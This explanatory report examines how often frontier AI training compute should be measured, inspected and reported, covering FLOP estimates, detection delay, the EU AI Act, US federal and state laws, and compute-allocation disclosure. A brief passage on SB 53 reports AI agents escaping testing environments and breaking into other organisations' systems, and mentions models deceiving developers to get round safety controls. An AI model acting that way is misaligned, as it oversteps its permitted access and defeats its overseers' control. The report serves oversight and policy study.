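# How often to measure, inspect and report the computing power used for frontier AI training

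## What compute monitoring measures, and the three intervals it has to set

Compute monitoring is the measuring, checking and reporting of the computing power, or "compute", that goes into AI models. It deals mostly with training, the stage when a developer builds a model from data, because only a few organisations have enough computing power to train the most capable models. Governments, researchers and AI companies have proposed monitoring to learn who is training such models, to check that developers keep to a limit or a safety rule, and to make AI agreements between states possible. Every proposal has to set how often to measure, check and report, and the proposed intervals range from every second to once per model.

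### How to count a training run

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to predict text. During training, the developer's software gives the model a batch of text, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this with the next batch. A training run is this whole process for one model. A frontier training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months.

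Almost all of the work consists of multiplying and adding numbers. One such step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total over a run measures the run's size. Laws that apply only to large models set their thresholds in the same unit. The usual way to count starts from the machines:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed of each chip (FLOP per second) × utilisation × time (seconds)

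Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice; they lose the rest while waiting for data from memory or from each other. NVIDIA's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic often used in training. If 100,000 H100s run at 40% utilisation for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they perform 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

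A verifier can count the chips, look up their speed and time the run. Utilisation is harder to measure, because it depends on what the chips were doing, and the developer knows that best. If the verifier cannot tell 30% utilisation from 50%, their estimate of the compute used may be off by two-thirds.

Another method estimates compute from the size of the model and its training data. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, so a model with 10^12 weights and 2 × 10^13 tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, discuss both methods for the purposes of the EU's AI Act. They warn that complex model designs make the count harder, and list agreement between the two methods as one way to verify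 a developer's figure. If the count from the chips is three times what the declared model needs, either the run was very wasteful or the chips also did other work.

Data centres hold chips of many makes, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry from public records, does this in its *AI Chip Sales* database by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit compares theoretical speeds, and Epoch AI treats it as an imperfect proxy for real performance.

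### Why chips are easier to watch than data or algorithms

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard case for monitoring compute. Chips are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy a dataset or a training program and send it abroad, and the owner may never notice. Large-scale training needs thousands of chips in one place, drawing a great deal of electricity, and a supplier can refuse to sell or rent them. Production and ownership are also concentrated. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, and Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the compute in its records at the end of 2025.

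Sastry and colleagues also describe computing power as easy to measure, report and verify, which is truer of the chips than of their use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference (running finished models for users) and research and development. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. An inspector who finds 100,000 busy chips therefore can't assume they are being used for a training run. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent nearly all their chips, so one company may hold the power readings while another knows what the chips were working on.

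Compute is also only a proxy for what a model can do. Sastry and colleagues concede that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and that some narrow models could be dangerous with very little compute.

### How large the quantities are, and how fast they grow

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated 5 November 2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Developers have achieved this by using more chips at once, training for longer and buying faster chips, all factors in the formula above. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that training compute for the most notable models had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010.

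The absolute size of the newest runs is much less certain. As of July 2026, the largest run Epoch AI had estimated was that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI (now SpaceXAI), at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. There appears to be no public estimate for any closed frontier model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) from 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025, so the evidence for the fivefold trend is weakest for the most recent period.

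Data centres are easier to see from outside. The largest known AI data centre in November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with computing power equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. In September 2024, the largest had the equivalent of 100,000. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the record had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, the latest date with a total, and that the stock of AI chips had tripled in a year. Some of those chips were not yet installed, so about 16 million H100-equivalents were running if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, and about 12 million if they take two. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times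 in 2023. On 18 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year.

If these trends hold, the largest data centre will grow by about a third and frontier training compute by about half between one quarterly report and the next.

### Sampling, inspection and reporting

A monitoring scheme has to set three intervals, which are easy to confuse. The sampling interval is the time between automatic measurements or log entries on a chip or in a data centre. The inspection interval is the time between checks of chips, logs or sites by a verifier, meaning the regulator, auditor or foreign state that does the checking. The reporting interval is the time between the developer's reports to a regulator or the public. Someone who calls for "continuous monitoring" may mean only that measurements are taken continuously, which leaves the inspection and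 reporting intervals unspecified.

In a hypothetical data centre with 100,000 H100s, about the size of the world's largest in September 2024, a meter on each chip records its power draw every second. Inspectors visit on the first of each month to go through the logs, and each quarter the developer sends the regulator an account of what the chips did and what it plans for them next. The meters produce 8.64 billion readings a day, too many for people to look through, so the inspectors use software to find periods when the power draw does not fit the developer's account.

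Suppose the developer has declared that 20,000 of these chips serve customers, but secretly starts using them to train a model on 3 April. The meters register the change within a second. Training usually keeps power draw high around the clock, whereas customer requests rise and fall over the day, so the log contains evidence of the switch from the first night. Inspectors don't read the log until 1 May, 28 days after the switch. If they miss the evidence then, their next chance is on 1 June, 59 days after the switch. The report for the quarter ending 30 June will leave the run out, because a developer that hides a run from inspectors is unlikely to declare it.

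Changing one interval at a time shows what each does. Taking ten readings a second instead of one would not lead to earlier discovery. With weekly visits, inspectors would have their first chance to discover the secret run within seven days. Monthly reports would not help them catch this developer, but would help them check other developers, because inspectors compare the logs with each developer's account, and a quarterly account can be three months out of date. If readings were taken only once a day, at a known hour, the developer could pause the secret run for each reading and then resume it.

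A meter at a data centre's grid connection measures the power used by cooling and other equipment as well as by the chips. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. Meters fitted next to the chips are more precise, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that such devices, which record energy use and traffic between chips, cannot show what the chips are computing.

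Reports can also be tied to training runs instead of calendar dates. The Board describes a scheme in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before it trains a highly capable model, and the company that rents out the chips confirms the notice before it grants access. The reporting interval is then the time between one large run and the next.

### Detection delay and detection probability

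Two quantities describe how well a set of intervals works. Detection delay is the time from the start of a violation to its discovery. Detection probability is the chance that the verifier discovers a given violation within a stated time. A target of catching 90% of violations needs a deadline, since the discovery may otherwise come after the developer has finished the model and copied its weights elsewhere. Discovering violations within 30 days is also of little use if inspectors find only one in ten.

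Inspectors' time is limited, so the two pull against each other. Suppose that a regulator can afford either a quick inspection every month, with a 20% chance of finding an ongoing violation, or a thorough one every six months, with a 90% chance. If the violation begins at a random point in the cycle and continues, and each inspection succeeds or fails independently of the last, the chances of discovery are these:

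| Time since the violation began | Quick monthly inspections | Thorough half-yearly inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 20% | 15% |
| 3 months | 49% | 45% |
| 6 months | 74% | 90% |

The quick inspections are slightly better for a regulator that needs to know within three months, and the thorough ones are clearly better for a regulator that can wait six. Neither would much worry a developer whose training run lasts a month. These numbers are invented, and the real chance of detection per inspection depends on how many chips the inspectors examine, but whatever the numbers are, the regulator has to set a deadline and a probability together.

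Delay can also be expressed in compute. At 40% utilisation, the 20,000 chips in the example perform about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP before the inspectors' first visit. A site the size of Colossus 2 would perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in a day under the same assumptions, if every chip worked on one run, and would reach Grok 4's total training compute in about ten days. The data centres of 2026 may therefore need more frequent inspections than those of 2024.

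### Regulators checking companies, and states checking each other

A domestic regulator has legal authority over the company, so it can demand documents and punish false reports. Employees can also tell it what they know. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that the EU, the US and China have all relied on audits and self-reporting, but that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. A quarterly report to a domestic regulator is still somewhat credible, because whoever signs it risks punishment for lying.

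That weight mostly disappears between rival states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) looks for methods that would work even against a state determined to conceal a violation. The verifier has to confirm that the declared uses of large-scale compute are what the developer claims, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. Reports help only with the declared uses. For the rest, the paper proposes overlapping methods, including security features inside chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, power sensors, protection for whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. A state could refuse to cooperate, but the paper suggests that others could presume a violation from the refusal, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

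The methods that allow the shortest intervals are the least ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to circumvent the chip features and external devices until research on them advances considerably, whereas interviews and whistleblower programmes need little new technology. Experts cited in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief disagree about hardware verification between states, with estimates ranging from a workable system in two years for tens of millions of dollars to no workable system at all. Even readings taken every second are of little use to a rival state that suspects tampering. The states most likely to face this problem are the United States and China. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the US share of AI compute delivered since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%.

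### The competing answers

Proposals for setting the three intervals differ widely. Some rules require a report when a training run crosses a compute threshold or is about to, and others require reports on fixed dates. One proposal would have companies disclose every two weeks, or even every day, how they divide their compute among research, serving customers, safety work and other uses. Some researchers would have inspectors examine randomly chosen chips and their logs, while others would measure continuously and check a sample of the results. Other proposals would shorten or lengthen the intervals as compute grows or the risk changes. Some people think developers should report as little as possible.

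## Reports required by law, at a compute threshold or on fixed dates

Lawmakers have mostly set intervals for reporting rather than for measurement or inspection. The EU requires a report at a compute threshold. The US government proposed quarterly reports in September 2024, but four months later a new president revoked the order they were based on. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that use compute to determine who has to report, but the reports cover risks and accidents.

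### The case for each design

Compute is a practical trigger for reports. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, notes that a developer can estimate the compute before training starts. Runs above a high threshold cost millions of dollars, so the rule doesn't affect universities and small companies. The regulator receives a report only when there is a new model to examine, and can then decide whether to require safety tests. The article proposes using the threshold only to identify models for this further review.

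Reporting by size also makes sense if dangerous abilities can appear suddenly as models grow, because a regulator then has good reason to look at each unusually large model when it is built instead of waiting for the next fixed date. The article's example is arithmetic in GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Early models in its development could hardly add or multiply, and performance rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. According to the article, though, all-or-nothing scoring is often the right measure, for instance when a calculation has to be exactly correct.

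However, a fixed threshold becomes less useful over time. The same article cites estimates that every nine months, better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute. At that rate, a developer in November 2026 could match a 10^26 FLOP model from October 2023 with about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both the EU and American thresholds. Meanwhile, frontier developers use more compute each year, so more of their models exceed the thresholds. Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP is already 50 times the EU threshold.

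An advantage of fixed dates is that the regulator knows when a report is missing. Suppose a regulator has heard nothing from a developer for a year. Under a threshold rule, the developer may have trained nothing large enough to report, or may have broken the law, and the regulator can't tell which without inspecting the chips. Under a quarterly rule, the developer has missed four deadlines, and the regulator could have written to it the day after the first.

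A regulator can also compare regular reports. A developer might report in April that it will train a large model on 50,000 chips starting in August, then report in July that it will use only 20,000. The regulator can then ask what the other 30,000 are for, which it would not know to ask after a single notification about one model.

A drawback of fixed dates is that developers have to write, and officials have to read, reports on quarters in which little happened. This extra work is one of the main arguments for reporting less often. The regulator also needs to know in advance who owes a report. Lawmakers who set fixed dates have also set a threshold, in FLOP, company revenue or both, to determine who must report.

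### The EU's two-week notification

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and stricter rules for those with "systemic risk", its term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. According to *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the EU's AI Office generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes systemic risk if training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

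The European Commission's *Article 52* then requires the developer to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold, so the developer has to report on compute itself. This wording predates the Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026. The Omnibus mainly changed the Act by postponing duties for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes software for screening job applicants.

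The deadline can come weeks earlier if the developer learns in advance that a model will cross the threshold. In the earlier example of a 100-day training run, the 100,000 H100s pass 10^25 FLOP on the third day, so a clock that started only then would give the developer until about day 17. But a company that sets aside 100,000 chips for 100 days already knows roughly how much compute that is. Recital 112 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, likewise states that training takes considerable planning, including the allocation of compute in advance, so developers can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold.

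Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, developers should estimate the total training compute before they start pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. If the estimate reaches the threshold, the two-week period for notifying the Commission begins. Erben and colleagues propose starting the period when a developer commits resources to pre-training, and want clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable certainty that a model will exceed the threshold. Without that guidance, two companies with the same plans could notify the Commission months apart. A developer that has rented chips for a year, but has not decided how many models to train on them, might not yet know whether any model will exceed the threshold.

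The date also depends on which compute is counted. Published estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, and there is no agreed standard. The AI Act counts all compute used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and synthetic data generation (in which a model writes training material). A model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, 1.5 × 10^24 of synthetic data generation and 10^24 of fine-tuning has a total of 1.05 × 10^25. Its developer has to notify the Commission, although the model's pre-training alone falls below the threshold.

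A developer can argue in the notification that its model does not pose a systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission disagrees, the developer can request a reassessment, but only after six months and with new evidence. The Commission may also designate a model itself if it finds out about one that the developer should have reported, according to *Art. 52 AI Act*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the provision. To find out about such a model, it would need another source of information, such as a whistleblower, a chip rental company or a public estimate.

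Article 52 requires only one notification per model. Repeated reporting comes from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also of July 2025, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories of its safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, explaining how they assessed the risks and why they consider them acceptable. They must update the report if those reasons no longer hold. For their most capable models on the market, they must also update it at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model will replace the model within a month.

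The Code's six-month limit adds a regular deadline to a threshold rule. Without it, a developer that notified the Commission in January and then spent the spring improving the same model would have no fixed date for telling the AI Office about the changes. But these updates concern risk. Developers record training compute in their technical documentation, which they keep and give to the AI Office on request, so the EU has no regular series of compute figures either.

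### The federal plan for quarterly reports

According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 set the first working compute threshold anywhere. Companies developing, or intending to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the federal government about their training plans, their protection of the weights, and the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model misbehave. Anyone with a very large computing cluster (connected machines that can work on one task) had to report its location and total computing power. The order required this information "on an ongoing basis" but set no interval.

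In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required a US company to file a notification each quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to start one within six months. The rule would also have applied to a company that had, or planned to acquire, a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and very fast connections between its machines. The Bureau would then have sent questions about the training, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests, and the company would have had 30 days to answer.

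A peak of 10^20 operations per second corresponds to 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, about the size of the largest known AI data centre at the time. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster takes 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. Any developer who could complete a reportable run within about a month would therefore have had to report its cluster. A developer with 25,000 H100s would have needed nearly four months, and would have had to report the run but not the cluster. Colossus 2 has 15 times the computing power at which the cluster rule would have applied.

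Because the notifications were quarterly and covered the next six months, a run planned six months ahead would normally have appeared in two of them before it started. Officials could have compared the plans with each other, and later with what the company had done. They would also have had a list of the largest clusters and their owners, which neither the EU notification nor any of the later state laws provides. The list would have helped them notice missing reports, because they could have questioned a company that had 200,000 chips but declared no training runs.

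The proposed requirements never took effect. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the Commerce Department never issued a final rule. The proposal so far provides no evidence on whether companies would have reported accurately or whether the Bureau had enough staff to use their reports.

### State laws on risk, incidents and audits

No federal law has replaced the revoked order, but three states have passed their own laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as sharing a template, with closely matching definitions, thresholds and structure. Their threshold is 10^26 operations, the same as in the federal order. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the official name of SB 315, counts toward the threshold the operations used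 in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material change. A developer can therefore cross the threshold months after the original run by continuing to train the same model.

These laws use compute only to determine which developers they cover. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer in Illinois has to publish the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, among other things, but not its training compute. The developer works out for itself whether it has passed 10^26 operations, and officials who doubted the answer would have little to check it against, because public estimates are lacking for the newest closed models.

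The regular reports cover developers' internal use of their own models. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this use. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Illinois has adopted the same duty, and defines catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Companies may use a model internally for some time before releasing it, for instance to write software, so a report due only at release would miss that period.

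This schedule is flexible. A developer can specify six months instead of three, and the state would have to argue that this was unreasonable. In Illinois, the duty covers "any assessment" of such risks, so a developer that made no assessment in a given quarter may have nothing to send. Officials know from the written schedule when to expect a summary, but if none arrives, they can't be sure why.

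Outsiders know even less, because the summaries go to the state confidentially and are exempt from California's public records law, as the law firm Sidley notes. An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal-use assessments public, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of a company that takes in more than $500 million.

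All three states also set deadlines for reports triggered by an incident rather than by a FLOP count. California gives developers 15 days from discovery, Illinois 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe that an incident occurred, and New York 72 hours. In California and Illinois, the limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The California legislature reasoned that prompt reports let public authorities respond while a risk is still emerging, according to the text reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025).

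Few events qualify, however. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had left testing environments and broken into the systems of other organisations. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says SB 53 covers only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe, though the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls. A break-in that hurts nobody and involves no such deception can fall outside the law, in which case neither the 15-day nor the one-day deadline applies. OpenAI wants California to broaden the law by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This monitoring would track what the models do but would not measure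 the compute they use.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like Illinois's, it requires large developers to file registration-style disclosures, name responsible contacts and help pay for supervision, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Officials can use the registrations to see who owes them reports. Also from 1 January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew every year and whenever its information changes materially.

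Only Illinois requires audits. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor, who has access to unredacted documents, reports on whether the company has substantially complied, where it has deviated from the rules, and how good its internal controls are. The company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

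This is the first inspection interval in a state AI law, and a year is a long time between audits. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the newest models at each audit will have used about five times as much compute as the newest models at the previous one. The audit also covers the company's safety framework and its public and confidential reports, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to count chips or read chip logs.

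The company still chooses and pays its auditor. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so they can keep working with them, as reported in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. California's laws of September 2026 regulate who may work as an AI auditor but don't require AI companies to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

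The table lists the main duties and the two federal schemes that no longer apply.

| Duty | Trigger | Interval or deadline | Recipient | Compute in the report? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Model passes 10^25 FLOP, or developer learns that it will | Once per model, within two weeks | European Commission | Yes | In force |
| EU Code of Practice, model reports | Release of a model with systemic risk, or a change in its risks | At least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | EU AI Office | No, mainly risk | Voluntary |
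| Executive Order 14110 | Model above 10^26 operations, or a very large cluster | "Ongoing", no interval set | US federal government | Yes | Revoked January 2025 |
| Commerce Department proposal | Run above 10^26 operations or very large cluster, current or planned within six months | Every quarter | Bureau of Industry and Security | Yes | Never adopted |
| California SB 53, internal use | Large developer of a model above 10^26 operations | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | No, risk | In force since January 2026 |
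| California SB 53, incidents | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Office of Emergency Services; the 24-hour report may go to another authority | No, incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, incidents | Safety incident | 72 hours | State of New York | No, incidents | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, internal use | Large developer of a model above 10^26 operations | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | State emergency management agency | No, risk | Enacted 2026 |
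| Illinois SB 315, incidents | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Emergency management agency and attorney general; the 24-hour report goes to a suitable authority | No, incidents | Enacted 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315, audit | Large developer of a model above 10^26 operations | Every year | Public summary; redacted report to the agency and attorney general | No, compliance | From January 2028 |

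The EU's notification duty is the only one in force in November 2026 that requires a developer to report training compute to a regulator without being asked, and it requires this only once per model.

### SB 53 in practice, and California's next plan

SB 53 is the oldest of the state laws. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, published a long study of it, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). According to the study, AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench the wrong policy, but waiting leaves the public exposed. The study describes SB 53 as a way to avoid both risks by letting companies design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and relying on public bodies to verify their claims.

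They consider the law a critical first step and see verification as most of the remaining work. They conclude that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. It must also prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over developing their successors. Other decisions remain open, including how much detail a company's safety framework should contain, how officials should sort through incident reports, and which companies the law should cover. The last decision depends partly on a compute figure that the law doesn't require companies to report.

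The study is more guidance for officials than a record of results. Its authors also have inside knowledge of the subject. One has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, and another to Anthropic, which has to file them. A more direct test of SB 53 would be to count how many quarterly summaries arrived on time and check whether any led officials to act, but outsiders can't do this because the summaries are confidential.

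A few days after the study, California's government proposed to go much further. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on 16 November, working with the Office of Emergency Services and outside experts. Governor Gavin Newsom presented it two days later. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Most incident reports would be due within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and a loss of control would count as an incident even if it hurt no one.

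The plan would also require companies to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, CalMatters reports. *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* adds that each company would report quarterly how it divides its compute, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research, and that the state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. Rob Wiblin, the podcast host who wrote the piece and campaigns for such rules, considers this the most important part of the plan.

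Under the 2024 federal proposal, officials would have learned which large runs and clusters existed, while under California's they would learn what the chips were used for. If a company moved half its compute from serving customers to automated research without changing the total, reports triggered by a FLOP threshold might never reveal the change, but an honest quarterly account of how the company used its chips would.

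The recommendations are not law. The legislature returns on 7 December 2026, and Wiblin notes that a law passed in 2027 would by default not take effect until January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect at once but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law passed in a special session needs a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, welcomed the plan's standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers, but did not mention the cap on automated research.

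Wiblin warns that the law has to define AI research in a way that companies can't evade by relabelling their work. An AI system that writes code for a company's customer service might also write code for the company's next model, and the company would decide how to classify the compute.

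## Fortnightly or daily disclosure of how companies use their compute

Outsiders would learn far more from quarterly accounts of the kind California is considering than they can find out now. Epoch AI, for example, estimates OpenAI's capacity from one power figure a year, by working out how many chips that much power would run given the mix NVIDIA was selling at the time (*AI Chip Users Documentation*). But some researchers think a quarter is too long. A company can move chips from serving customers to research within days, and the research itself may speed up. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, consider scenarios in which AI systems do much of the research and large jumps in capability come every week or even every day.

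In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute, for example every two weeks, and that outside auditors check the figures. They call this "verified compute allocation disclosure". They want it as a basis for "pacing", which means deliberately delaying when AI systems reach a given level of capability. To do this, companies would shift compute from making models more capable to serving customers and doing safety research.

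In a blog post, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. They doubt that a year would be enough and want governments to use it to set up something more durable. One candidate is Plan A, a deal between the US and China. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that, under Plan A, data centres that train AI would have to enter basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, in a public database.

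### From workload logs to a published report

The company first builds a database of every job run on its chips. For each job, it records the chip type, the time window, who started it and how many GPU-hours it used (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). For a research job, it also stores the code and datasets, with links to the AI agent that launched the job and to any jobs that followed from it. When a finished model answers requests from customers or the company's own staff, the company records the model, the amount of text and whether any of that text will be used for training. It keeps the transcript unless it has promised the customer not to store data.

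The links between jobs matter because AI agents now start much of the work. An engineer's question to an internal coding assistant may use little compute, but the assistant might then launch an experiment on thousands of chips. The links let an auditor trace the experiment back to the question.

Next, the company sorts the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it helps make models more capable in any way, even if it also makes them safer. This covers experiments on algorithms and data, training better models, and any internal use of AI for these purposes. By this rule, if the customer-service coding agent in Wiblin's warning also wrote code for the next model, writing that code would count as capabilities work.

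Dean and Larsen admit that they have no precise definition of capabilities work and that there are many edge cases. Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to supply a definition in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* Because companies will reframe their work to escape the label, Westover and Sheffield would rather label harmless work as capabilities than miss work that speeds up AI. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. They reject it because they want companies to have room for safety research, and because giving customers access to models spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. If auditors found the definition too hard to apply, they would consider dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work or narrow product development.

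According to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), a good accounting standard should be hard to game without discouraging responsible risk management. However, if a strict rule counts safety tests that also help improve a model towards a cap, a company close to the cap has a reason to run fewer of them.

The company then converts its totals into H100-equivalents or a similar unit and estimates how much compute was idle in spare chips, chips down for repair and new racks not yet in use. The published report gives the overall split, the method, the conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be selected.

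Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel where false statements carry penalties. They would begin with the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, then move to financial disclosures or a dedicated law with stronger penalties.

### One fortnight in numbers

A hypothetical company has 270,000 H100s and 100,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips. Each TPU is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, so the total is 500,000 H100-equivalents. A fortnight has 336 hours, so the company has to account for 168 million H100-equivalent hours. The table divides these hours using the shares in Dean and Larsen's two illustrations, one without pacing and one with capabilities held to 20%.

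| Use | Share without pacing | Million hours | Share with pacing | Million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers, not used for training | 19% | 31.9 | 51% | 85.7 |
| Serving customers, also used for training | 2% | 3.4 | 1% | 1.7 |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 6.7 | 11% | 18.5 |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 107.5 | 19% | 31.9 |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 6.7 | 11% | 18.5 |
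| Idle | 7% | 11.8 | 7% | 11.8 |

Customer conversations that feed back into training count as capabilities, so the capabilities total is 66% in the first case and 20% in the second.

An auditor can check the idle figure by subtracting the logged hours from the hours available. The remainder is 11.8 million hours, equivalent to 35,000 H100s for the whole fortnight. If those chips were secretly training a model at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The auditor therefore needs evidence, such as power readings, that the chips were idle.

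The 30 project descriptions are likely to include any large project. In the version without pacing, a project that takes a tenth of the "other research" compute occupies 2,000 H100-equivalents and has a 96% chance of being picked at least once in 30 independent draws. A project that takes a hundredth has only a 26% chance. If that smaller project continues through six fortnightly disclosures, each with a fresh sample, the chance rises to 84%, whereas a single quarterly disclosure with 30 draws would leave it at 26%. In either case, readers get the company's own description of the project, which an auditor would have to compare with the logged code.

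### The auditor and the 6% claim

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief on verification lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that outsiders can verify today or in the near future. Dean and Larsen, however, argue that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. Executives could lie, staff could mislead them, and the labels could drift in the company's favour without anyone intending to deceive. They still expect the reports to prompt a good deal of internal checking, since a chief executive and board would not want to put their names to false figures.

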